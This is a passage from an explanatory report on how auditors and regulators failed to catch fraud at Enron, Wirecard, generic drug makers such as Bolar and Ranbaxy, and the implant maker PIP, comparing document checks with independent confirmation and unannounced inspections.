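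Fees and dual roles show a motive, but they don't show that any particular judgement would have been different without them. Some partners may have sincerely believed that a deal was acceptable if it met the letter of the rules. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, calculated that six accounting techniques produced 96 percent of Enron's reported profit for 2000 and let it report debt of $10.2 billion instead of $22.1 billion. In his final report, he concluded that a court could find that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers breach their duties.

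Permissive judgement therefore best explains most of what Andersen approved, and Andersen was plausibly permissive because it had lost its independence. Chewco is a partial exception because, if Berardino was right, Andersen lacked a fact that would have settled the question under any reading of the rules. Reliance on controls explains the directors' conduct better than Andersen's.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its business.

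### Wirecard's outside partners

At Wirecard the auditors faced a plainer question, which was whether the money was there.

Wirecard handled card payments for online shops. A business called an acquirer collects the customer's money through the card network and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. The acquirer holds back some of the money for a while in case customers demand refunds. Wirecard owned a bank that did this work, but it claimed to use outside companies for some shops. This was its third-party acquiring business, and the main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines, and Senjo (formerly Rising Sun) in Singapore.

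The most detailed account of how EY audited that business is Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss*, usually called the Wambach report after its lead investigator, Martin Wambach. He and three other auditors examined EY's files for a German parliamentary inquiry in spring 2021. They did not judge the audits as a whole, and they treated any check EY had not documented as not done.

Wirecard said it used outside partners for some shops because they sold pornography or gambling, and it could have lost its Visa licence by handling too much of that trade. It used them for others because its bank had no licence in the countries where those shops were. Wirecard said that it found the shops, looked after them and bore the risk of refunds, while the partners processed the payments and owed it a commission. By 2014 this business accounted for half of Wirecard's revenue and three-quarters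 of its operating profit before depreciation.

The partners' commission payments to Wirecard were due after six to nine months, but by agreement the partners could keep the money as security against refunds. The faster the business grew, the more security they could require. Wirecard's accounts could therefore show rising profits and growing assets while the partners paid it little or no cash. According to Wirecard, much of the security was held from 2015 in escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money on behalf of others. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small firm in Singapore.

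The business looked strange even on Wirecard's own figures. It earned a higher margin than Wirecard's bank did on similar work, although outsiders did most of the processing. Wirecard said the higher margin came from taking on risky customers, but EY's files recorded no case of a partner drawing on the security.

EY relied partly on two controls that it had identified in the third-party business and rated "effective". In the first, Wirecard compared the partners' statements with its own sales expectations and, for two partners, with the payment system. In the second, it reviewed the partners' estimates of how much security they needed. Rödl & Partner found that both controls worked only on totals and could not show whether any single payment was late, because the partners' invoices had no numbers and nobody could match them to incoming money. EY knew that two controls were not enough, and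 in May 2015 it discussed 14 requirements for the business with Wirecard. For an outside payment processor that Wirecard's bank used, EY obtained independent reports on the processor's own controls. Nothing in EY's files indicates that it considered getting such reports for Al Alam, PayEasy or Senjo.

But EY did not stop at controls. In every year it also ran substantive tests of the balances themselves.

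### What EY accepted, year by year

In 2014, EY asked the three partners to confirm what they owed Wirecard. All three confirmed the exact amounts, including €62.5 million from PayEasy. EY also looked for payments and found €23 million credited to PayEasy's account that had come from a different company. An auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but the file contains no further work on it.

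EY's forensic specialists then tried to find out whether PayEasy existed. In March 2015 a colleague in Manila went to the address Wirecard had supplied and learned that PayEasy had moved out. The building's managers did not know where it had gone. PayEasy's website did not work, and its telephone was always busy. It was on the official register, but its latest filing dated from 2011.

The Manila office reported its findings at 7.26 a.m. on 13 March. At 9.27 someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, with an explanation about outdated registry files. Marsalek sent it to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY at 9.58. Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone had tried to verify the email. EY recorded that it had no objections and signed the accounts less than four weeks later.

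In 2015, letters from the trustee, Citadelle, became the evidence for the balances in the new escrow accounts. The letters for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and nothing in the files showed that Citadelle had sent them directly to the auditors. One named the wrong Wirecard subsidiary as the owner of the money. Citadelle's contract gave Wirecard no right to see bank statements.

EY at first thought the escrow money should not be recorded as cash, because it was tied up as security. It changed its mind, reasoning that Wirecard could replace the security with a bank guarantee within three months. The files contained no evidence that any bank had offered one. Wirecard's case for booking the partners' full fees as its own revenue rested largely on statements from its management. Ten experienced auditors prepared or approved the EY memorandum that accepted this treatment, though some reviewed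 only parts of it.

EY also made test purchases on customers' websites and used screenshots to trace them through Al Alam's system. Rödl & Partner concluded from this that outside customers existed. But a few genuine purchases don't show how much business there was, and the record of these purchases came from Al Alam's own system.

In 2016 EY had its clearest chance to stop approving Wirecard's accounts. A partner in EY's Indian office warned of suspected fraud in an Indian business that Wirecard had bought, and reported that its finance chief had offered him a personal reward for accepting false revenue. EY began a forensic inquiry, but Wirecard was slow to supply data. On 29 March 2017 EY told Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management, that it would qualify its audit opinion unless it received answers to more than 20 questions.

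The answers were mainly oral and written statements from management, including people the allegations concerned. The forensic team reported finding signs of deliberately inflated earnings and said three other allegations were still pending. EY still gave the group accounts a clean opinion on 5 April, a week after its warning.

Nobody at EY seems to have noticed how flawed the Citadelle letters from that audit were. Two were dated 2 December 2016. When Rödl & Partner opened the electronic copies in EY's files with the standard software on EY's computers, it found that someone had pasted in the signatures and company stamps as separate images. In one letter, a reader could move them around the page with a mouse. The images were time-stamped mid-February 2017, ten weeks after the date on the letters.

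For the 2017 accounts, EY again accepted confirmations from Citadelle and the partners, and unaudited summaries of the partners' finances. PayEasy's figures implied that its gross margin had fallen from 11 percent in 2014 to 0.24 percent, while Wirecard's margin on the same business had risen. The forensic inquiry into the Indian allegations ended in April 2018. The investigators wrote that they had found transactions and connections that could support the allegations but neither confirmed nor refuted them. EY's audit team concluded that nothing in the investigators' work affected the accounts.

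For the **2018** audit, EY finally obtained audited accounts from PayEasy and Senjo, and Wirecard had rewritten its contracts to support its accounting more clearly. Citadelle's letter was now addressed to EY but, unlike the earlier ones, gave no account numbers. It arrived by email on 11 April 2019, the day before the date printed on it. Rödl & Partner also noted that Wirecard had bought the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo, yet EY did not audit those systems.

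### How a direct check became another document

The usual lesson is that EY should have controlled the confirmation process. An auditor who asks a bank to confirm a deposit should choose the address, send the request and receive the answer without the client's help. Letters that arrive through the client are little more reliable than the client's own records, and EY's files did not establish whether the early Citadelle letters had come that way.

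That rule would not have been enough. Rödl & Partner found nothing irregular in how EY sent its requests to Wirecard's partners Al Alam, PayEasy and Senjo from 2015 to 2017 and collected the replies. The replies were still weak evidence, because EY was asking the partners to vouch for a business that only they and Wirecard could see. The trustee's letters had the same weakness. The man who signed one of its 2016 letters was also company secretary at Senjo, and EY could have linked the two roles through an identity number in its own files. Nobody at EY appears to have followed this up.

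Rödl & Partner suggested that EY could also have written to the shops whose payments the partners supposedly handled, or compared the partners' statements with the shops' fee terms. The simplest check was to ask OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have the money in escrow accounts. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY had gone several years without asking OCBC for confirmation.

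After the *Financial Times* published documents in October 2019 suggesting that much of Wirecard's third-party business was fictitious, the company's supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the business's revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. It had received neither the original bank records nor adequate data on the underlying transactions, and the trustee did not cooperate. Wirecard had at first announced that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulation, although KPMG had been unable to verify this business, the most profitable part of the company.

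By then Wirecard had replaced Citadelle with a lawyer in Manila and claimed that the escrow money, now €1.9 billion, was in two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI. In March 2020, EY received letters in both banks' names for its audit of the 2019 accounts. The letters were addressed to EY, so they looked like the direct evidence that had been missing. In June EY asked the banks to verify them. Both replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their client. The governor of the Philippine central bank said that none of the money appeared to have entered the country's financial system.

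EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the €1.9 billion was missing, according to the EU securities regulator's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (ESMA, 2020). The company filed for insolvency three days later.

So even a well-designed substantive test can fail if somebody tampers with the answer on its way to the auditor, or if the person answering is part of the deception. The March letters show how hard it can be to tell whether a reply is reliable, since even a letter from a bank may come from a dishonest junior employee. The test worked once EY put the question to people at the banks who had no connection with the trustee. The difficulty with Chewco was different, because the money and the partnership were real but, according to Berardino, Andersen did not have a side agreement that changed their meaning. Asking the bank whether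 it had provided $11.4 million would not have helped unless the auditor had also asked what the bank received in return.

In terms of the four assumptions in section 1, Wirecard is mainly a case of false records, whereas Enron's inaccurate accounting was often built on accurate records. More testing alone would have helped an auditor much more at Wirecard than at Enron, provided the tests involved checking with someone independent.

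### Was EY deceived?

EY says it was the victim of an "elaborate and sophisticated fraud" by many parties in several countries, and that even a thorough audit may not uncover collusion on that scale. This defence has some merit, because German auditing standards let an auditor assume that documents are genuine unless there are signs to the contrary, and an audit is not a criminal investigation. Rödl & Partner acknowledged both points, and added that fraud is harder to detect when senior managers take part. EY also eventually discovered the false bank letters and refused to sign.

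Public supervisors missed it too. ESMA's reviewers, who tried to avoid hindsight, criticised Germany's accounting enforcement panel for not selecting Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination despite reports in the international media. They also found that the panel and BaFin, the financial regulator, should have extended their later examination to the third-party business before October 2019.

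But auditors lose the right to trust a document once they have reason to doubt it, and EY had found such reasons itself. Its staff could not find PayEasy. One of its partners reported the fraud allegations in India. In 2016 its researchers obtained a credit report that put Al Alam's annual revenue at $3 million, when Al Alam was claiming hundreds of millions. EY can fairly say that others deceived it, but this does not explain why it repeatedly took its doubts to Wirecard's managers and accepted what they told it.

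In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, Apas, also faulted EY, finding that it had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. Apas fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban was the more serious penalty for EY, because the €500,000 fine was tiny for a firm of its size.

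The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers opened in Munich in December 2022. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary at the centre of the third-party business, has testified for the prosecution that the business was a sham. Braun denies the charges. He says the business existed and that Marsalek and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. Marsalek fled in June 2020. In 2025, a Singapore court convicted the director of Citadelle of falsifying letters about the escrow balances, which supports EY's claim that outsiders lied to it.

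Investors have sued EY for billions of euros, partly because there is so little left to recover from Wirecard. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders' damages claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors in the insolvency. Earlier that year, in February, the Bavarian Supreme Court held that investors could not pursue their claims over EY's audit opinions in the collective test case meant to settle questions common to thousands of them. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether EY owes them anything for certifying money that did not exist.

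## How did generic drug makers win approval with false test data?

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine that another company sells once patents on the original no longer prevent it. The FDA must first approve the copy, and it decides largely by reading the results of tests that the maker ran or paid for. It does not normally repeat those tests. EY could have asked a bank in Singapore about Wirecard's cash, but an FDA reviewer usually has no third party to ask because nobody else has tested the drug.

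Generic drug makers have submitted false test data in at least two ways. In the 1980s, some American manufacturers sent laboratories the brand-name drug instead of their own copy. In the 2000s, Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, reported false dates for tests of how well its drugs keep in storage. According to the US government, it also reported results for samples that did not exist.

### What a generic maker has to show

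The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created an abbreviated application for generic drugs, which does not require the maker to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. According to the FDA, the applicant relies on an approved drug as the reference for its copy.

The copy must contain the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form. It must also be bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. In the test, volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over several hours. Statisticians compare the two products' peak concentration and total exposure. For each measure, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original normally has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. If a company secretly tests the original against itself, the ratio should be close to 1,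 whatever is in the company's own capsules.

Finally, the maker has to show that the drug is stable. It keeps samples in chambers at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, typically after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The expiry date on the packet depends on these results.

Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generics office for ten years, said in 2009, "We depend on that information to be truthful." *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* investigation of Ranbaxy, quotes him and explains why a company might be tempted to lie. The first company to challenge a patent successfully can sell the only generic for six months, at up to 80 percent of the brand-name price. When other generics arrive, the price falls to about 5 percent.

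### The brand-name drug in a generic capsule

Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure drug, was hard to copy. John Dingell, the congressman who led an investigation of the generics industry, blamed the original's poor formulation. He believed it had kept out every competitor except two that were willing to cheat, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet.

The two were Vitarine and Bolar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*, Vitarine admitted in 1989 that it had won approval by putting SmithKline's product into its own capsules. Vitarine's chief executive said he had not known about it.

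Bolar had done the same. In late 1986 it sent capsules to PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, which tested them without knowing they held the brand-name ingredients. The FDA approved Bolar's version in August 1987. The deception came out after Mark Perkal, the laboratory's chief scientist, heard about Vitarine in June 1989 and looked at the Bolar samples he still had. Their colour matched SmithKline's product more closely than Bolar's.

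Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* summarises the statement of facts that prosecutors filed with Perkal's guilty plea. According to the statement, two Bolar executives then came to Baltimore, admitted the substitution and asked to replace the samples before the FDA collected them. Perkal refused several times. The executives threatened to withdraw their business, leave earlier bills unpaid and bring the laboratory down with them. The three men then flew to New York to consult Perkal's rabbi, and Perkal gave in. A Bolar executive swapped the samples on 28 June, two days before FDA investigators came for them.

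The original test of Bolar's capsules was real, and the laboratory had no part in the deception at that stage. A reviewer could have checked every blood measurement in the file without finding anything wrong. But the records described a different product from the one Bolar sold, so the fourth assumption in section 1 failed. Section 8 discusses the same problem in AI models.

An earlier warning came in 1982, when PharmaKinetics refused to test another batch of Bolar tablets because they did not look right to its staff. It wrote to Bolar that it believed they were Mellaril, a brand-name psychiatric drug. Bolar sent new tablets, the laboratory tested those, and the FDA approved the drug. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* says the FDA found the letter only during its investigation seven years later. An FDA spokesman said the version on sale was "the real thing".

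Another company, Par, switched a sample while FDA inspectors were on the premises. Dingell suspected Par was hiding a substitution like Vitarine's, while the FDA thought the original sample might have lacked an ingredient. Dingell doubted a routine inspection would have caught it, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*. Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged* reported that by September 1989 five companies had been publicly suspected of switching samples for bioequivalence tests, but the FDA had confirmed only two cases.

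Three former employees of the FDA's generics division pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from manufacturers to speed up approvals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Investigation*. Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), by a former official of the generics office, describes stability data that arrived by fax within hours of a request, and false walls that hid secret manufacturing rooms.

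Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, and the FDA adopted a policy for dealing with fraudulent applications. According to Eban, the FDA also began to require three large trial batches, an inspection, and bioequivalence tests by an independent company before it approved a generic. The last requirement would not have stopped Bolar, because PharmaKinetics was already an independent company. A 1993 rule on keeping reserve samples of the tested drug addressed the problem more directly, because the FDA can compare those samples with the product on sale. But PharmaKinetics had also kept samples. They revealed the fraud when Perkal looked at them, but he then let the client replace them, so they could no longer serve as evidence.

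### What Ranbaxy's own staff found

In August 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to find out how reliable the company's test data was. The World Health Organization (WHO) had inspected Vimta, a laboratory that tested AIDS drugs for Ranbaxy, and found identical readings for different patients, which looked to Kumar and Thakur like invented results.

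Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with what it had on file. According to his later lawsuit, quoted in Pink Sheet (2013), Thakur asked for the raw data behind the AIDS drugs, including patient records and chromatograms, the traces a laboratory instrument produces when it separates and measures the substances in a sample. According to Eban, who obtained more than 1,000 internal documents, the resulting report found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had won approval for in Brazil since 2000. For many other countries, it had submitted data that was made up or came from different products.

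In late 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board, in a 24-slide presentation, that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling the regulators. He resigned within two days and later said that the board and senior management had not supported him. Thakur left in April 2005 and began writing to regulators that August.

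Former employees also told Eban that Ranbaxy had evaded the rules introduced after 1989. They said it tested small research batches but described them to the FDA as the much larger trial batches, and sometimes used the brand-name drug in place of its own in bioequivalence tests. Kathy Spreen, an American executive, became suspicious when the blood-level curves for two of Ranbaxy's drugs exactly matched those for the originals, because even two batches of the same drug never match that well.

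No court has ruled on most of this. A former Ranbaxy official disputes Thakur's account of their conversation, and Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, denied any misconduct. Vimta said it had done its studies properly and had not intended them for use outside India. The internal slides are strong evidence of what Kumar told the directors, but they do not prove which false data reached the FDA. The FDA's findings and Ranbaxy's later guilty plea are better evidence for that.

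### Which data were false

The best-documented falsehoods concern stability tests. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false test dates for batches of four antibiotics made at its plant in Dewas. The company had tested them weeks or months later than it said. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

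Ranbaxy also admitted that it had kept samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods before testing them, and that it had not told the FDA. The refrigerator was at 4°C (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). The logbooks did not identify the samples or record how long they had been there. Nobody could therefore check the possible defence that, because cold slows decay, a sample taken out of its chamber at three months and chilled might still give roughly the three-month result.

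An audit that Ranbaxy carried out with an outside consultant and sent to the FDA in 2007 shows the scale of the errors most clearly. The FDA (2009) set out the results in a letter to the company about its plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India. The auditors checked 171 stability reports on samples stored in refrigerators. All 171 gave wrong test dates, and the auditors found 122 instances of wrong test results. Applications still awaiting approval contained 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in results, and 15 approved applications contained another 1,676 errors of various kinds.

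Many of these may have been copying mistakes, and the audit found that every sample from the refrigerators met its specification. But the FDA had reasons to suspect more than mistakes. In one application, Ranbaxy had reported a passing result for an impurity that was over the limit. For two other drugs, it sent the FDA corrected test dates in August 2006 and then kept filing the false ones. At Batamandi, a unit of the same site, manufacturing records had the signatures or initials of employees who were not in the building on the days in question.

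The most serious official claim is about Dewas. The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) alleged that Ranbaxy had submitted stability results at least 19 times, across at least five applications, when it had no samples to test. It also alleged that the company had tested samples from at least 89 batches between one and 18 months after the dates it reported. Ranbaxy settled that case without a trial, so these remained allegations.

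### The inspections

In December 2004, weeks after Kumar's presentation, FDA inspectors visited Paonta Sahib and found no problems. They came back in February 2006 and found that the plant routinely threw away raw data and that its stability chambers were full of samples with no logbooks.

The FDA had told Ranbaxy about the second inspection almost three months in advance, which was normal for foreign plants, and Thakur had warned the agency that senior managers were "camped out" at both sites to produce documents. But in 2006 the inspectors had Thakur's information about where to look, which they had lacked in 2004. A single pair of visits can't prove much, and conditions at the plant may have changed in between, but the comparison suggests that good information helped the inspectors even though the company had time to prepare.

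Ranbaxy also knew about some of the problems before the FDA did. According to Florence and colleagues, the company admitted in its plea that outside consultants had told it in 2003 and 2005 that its plants were breaking manufacturing rules and that its stability testing was deficient. A certifier who reads only what the maker chooses to send may never see an audit like that. In late 2006, the FDA asked for reports by another consultant, Parexel. Ranbaxy claimed they were confidential, and prosecutors had to go to court for them in 2008.

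### From warning letter to guilty plea

The FDA acted slowly. In June 2006 it stopped considering new applications from Paonta Sahib, but this did not affect the drugs already on sale. On 16 September 2008 it barred 30 generic drugs made at Dewas and Paonta Sahib from entering the United States. Eban notes that the FDA had approved 11 of them after Thakur first contacted the agency.

In February 2009 the FDA placed the Paonta Sahib plant under its Application Integrity Policy, the fraud policy it had adopted after the earlier scandal. The FDA stopped its scientific review of any application containing data from the plant until it had assessed whether the data were valid. In effect, this shifted the burden of proof from the FDA to the company. The revision history of FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* records no removal of the plant since.

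The policy had limited effect because it applied to a single site. Ranbaxy had planned to make its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted. It moved production to a factory in the United States, and the FDA approved the drug in November 2011. Sales in the first six months came to $600 million. A year after the approval, the company recalled millions of the pills because some contained glass particles. The FDA denied that its approval process was to blame.

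In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement that kept drugs from the affected plants out of the American market until the plants met the rules. Ranbaxy had to withdraw any applications that contained false data, set up an office of data reliability and hire an outside expert to audit its applications, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Under the *Ranbaxy consent decree agreement* (2012), the company could ask the FDA to treat an application as unaffected if the expert certified that the suspect data were trivial or irrelevant to its approval. The FDA kept the final decision, but it would again depend partly on someone the manufacturer had hired.

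The American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies on 13 May 2013. One was for selling adulterated drugs, two were for failing to file required reports, and four were for making false statements to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, including Thakur's lawsuit, from which he received about $48.6 million. The civil settlement did not determine whether the claims were true, except for the conduct covered by the guilty plea. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

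The problems continued after the plea. The FDA barred drugs from two more of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014. Sun Pharma, another Indian company, absorbed Ranbaxy in 2015 and received a letter about non-compliance at Mohali as late as May 2023, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

### Were the drugs themselves defective?

We cannot tell from false records how many patients took bad tablets. When the FDA (2009) halted the Paonta Sahib applications, it said it had no evidence that the plant's drugs failed their specifications and had identified no health risk from Ranbaxy products on sale. It had tested nearly 100 samples of the company's drugs during the criminal investigation.

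That reassurance was too broad, at least for Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of an acne drug. FDA inspectors had taken samples in 2006 and found that the drug broke down well before its expiry date. Ranbaxy had known since January 2003 that one batch had failed a stability test, but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. The company also knew by the summer of 2007 that some batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were out of specification, but did not tell the FDA or start a recall until October. It admitted both delays in its plea.

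*Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (Law360, 2013), by five lawyers who defend drug companies, argues that manufacturing rules are imprecise and that a breach which leaves the drug unaffected should not normally make its maker liable for defrauding public health programmes. This is reasonable as a point about damages, but it is less convincing for stability data, because without genuine tests nobody knows whether the drug is unaffected.

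Tests of drugs on sale suggest that gross defects are uncommon. In 2020 FDA scientists reported on 252 samples of medicines that are difficult to make, and all of them met the standards for consistent dose and for how the drug dissolves. But the study did not test for every possible defect, such as an unexpected impurity. In 2019 Valisure, an independent laboratory, had reported finding NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in the heartburn drug ranitidine. The FDA objected that the heat used in Valisure's test created NDMA. The FDA's own tests found lower levels, but in 2020 it asked companies to withdraw the drug because NDMA could build up in storage. Neither the 252-sample study nor the ranitidine tests measured the defect rate for generics as a whole.

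### Raw records and surprise visits

In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA said it expects companies to keep the original electronic data from laboratory instruments, along with an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. An inspector can use these files to check whether someone ran a "three-month" and a "nine-month" test on the same afternoon. An audit trail would not have exposed Bolar, because the instruments in Baltimore recorded genuine measurements of the wrong capsules.

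In May 2025 the FDA also announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants, as it already did in the United States. This should make it harder to forge documents just before or during a visit, as Thakur had accused Ranbaxy of doing. Unannounced visits are less useful for catching false results that a company filed years ago, unless inspectors also check the raw data behind them.

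Outside laboratories remain a weak point. In 2024 the FDA told companies that it would not accept bioequivalence studies from Synapse Labs, an Indian contract laboratory, because it doubted the laboratory's data. The agency asked companies that had relied on Synapse to repeat their studies elsewhere, and it stopped rating the affected generics as interchangeable with the originals.

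## How did PIP breast implants stay certified while filled with industrial silicone?

In the 2000s, a European maker of breast implants could sell them without its certifier ever testing one. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, told its certifier that it filled its implants with a medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. French criminal investigators found that from October 2002 it had also used a cheaper industrial gel that nobody had approved. PIP stayed certified until French inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010. An estimated 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had its implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.

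### What the certifier had to check

Directive 93/42, a European law of 1993, set the rules for medical devices. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the manufacturer was legally responsible for its products. For riskier devices, it also had to hire a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. Manufacturers chose their own notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection group. The notified body reviewed the company's quality management system and, for the riskiest devices, the design file. If it approved them, the company could put the CE mark on its product and sell it across the European Economic Area.

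The directive allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits and run tests, but did not require it to do so routinely. TÜV Rheinland did neither at PIP. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), a statement on the end of the German lawsuits, the company says it certified PIP's quality management system, as European law required for this type of device, and never tested the implants.

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the dates of PIP's approvals. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after breast implants had moved into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its design. It did so on 25 February, and TÜV certified the design on 15 March. The file specified NuSil gel, but PIP bought none of that gel in 2004.

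### Audits by appointment

TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. However, a second ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), refers to large and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. The auditors, from TÜV's French subsidiary, found these departures but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. They also grew closer to the company over time.

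PIP always knew when the auditors were coming. Before each audit, its employees hid the unapproved gel and deleted purchases of it from the computerised purchasing records. The auditors received batch documents and production instructions that described the approved gel.

In November 2003, 13 months after the switch, Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, also carried out an announced three-day audit of PIP. According to its *Quality System Audit Report*, the auditor reviewed the purchasing procedures, two purchase orders and three production records, and found them all acceptable. The auditor objected that open doors could let dust, birds and insects into the raw materials area, and that PIP did not separately identify deliveries of material with the same lot number. The auditor took no samples and concluded that PIP's quality system complied with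 ISO 9001 and with the equivalent standard for medical devices.

An auditor who checks a sample of the purchase orders on file can tell whether staff fill them in properly, but will not find any that somebody has deleted or notice that the company has stopped ordering something it needs.

### Twenty thousand implants and no approved gel

PIP hid its purchases of industrial silicone but did not fake purchases of NuSil, the approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation, the criminal investigation found that the recorded NuSil purchases were genuine and that they fell sharply from 2002. In 2004, PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors visited on 24–26 November that year. They acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department during their audits, and the court held that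 they should have noticed the discrepancy.

TÜV argued that this check was more complicated than it sounds. PIP also made implants with other fillings and bought many raw materials, including other NuSil silicones. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for this gel, calculate how much the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. These difficulties could excuse missing a 10 percent shortfall, but they don't explain 2004 well, because PIP could have managed without buying any gel only if it had stored about as much as three years' production had required. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much it had delivered, the equivalent of asking Wirecard's banks about its money. The court thought this would have settled the matter.

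In terms of the four assumptions in section 1, PIP's batch records were false and described a different product from the one it sold. But its genuine records of gel purchases and implant production contradicted them, so the case counts less against process evidence than it first appears to. Auditors could have caught PIP without cutting open an implant if they had compared the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made, instead of checking procedures one by one.

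### Compliant samples, then ruptures

The French health products agency, AFSSAPS, inspected PIP in June 2001, two months after the company began selling its silicone implants. The inspectors found a significant number of discrepancies, but PIP's answers satisfied the agency and samples of the implants passed their tests. AFSSAPS did not inspect PIP again until 2010. It later described its dealings with the company in *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, which the health minister requested in December 2011.

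The test results may well have been correct, since criminal investigators dated PIP's switch to a different gel to more than a year later. But nobody repeated the tests after the switch, so this outcome evidence was out of date.

For the next several years, the agency relied on TÜV's factory audits and on incident reports, including reports of ruptures, from surgeons and PIP. TÜV did not send the agency its annual reports, and it told the French courts that the rules did not make it a recipient of the incident reports.

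Health professionals reported six ruptures in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009, but the agency calculated that PIP's rupture rate remained similar to that of other manufacturers until 2009. This comparison relied on ruptures being reported. Between March 2010 and December 2011, after the fraud had become public, the agency received 11 times as many reports about PIP implants as in the previous nine years, and many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. One surgeon had written to the agency repeatedly without getting a reply.

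A growing number of reports, the surgeon's warnings and a tip-off led the agency to summon PIP in late 2009. The company's answers were inconsistent, so inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and discovered the fraud. The agency suspended sales on 29 March. Its laboratory tests showed that the gel varied from batch to batch and caused irritation when injected into the skin of rabbits. The gel in many implants did not match PIP's own records. Experts found no evidence that PIP implants carried a greater cancer risk than other implants, but the government advised women to have them removed as a precaution because they could rupture early and cause inflammation.

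AFSSAPS and the French courts disagreed about whether an unannounced inspection would have exposed PIP sooner. AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think so, given how elaborate the fraud was. The courts concluded that it would necessarily have done so, because employees hid the gel only after they learned of an audit. That is a strong claim, since inspectors would still have had to look in the right storeroom. But the courts had evidence about how the concealment worked, whereas the agency was reviewing its own failure to inspect. AFSSAPS nevertheless recommended more unannounced inspections, and wanted inspectors always to compare raw materials with finished products during them.

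### What did TÜV owe the patients?

In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable and awarded about 1,700 women €3,000 each as an advance on compensation. According to CMS, the court thought that notified bodies take on a public role and that TÜV's job was easy because only one gel was authorised. The court faulted TÜV for never making unannounced visits and for failing to compare gel purchases with production. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. By then TÜV had paid €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

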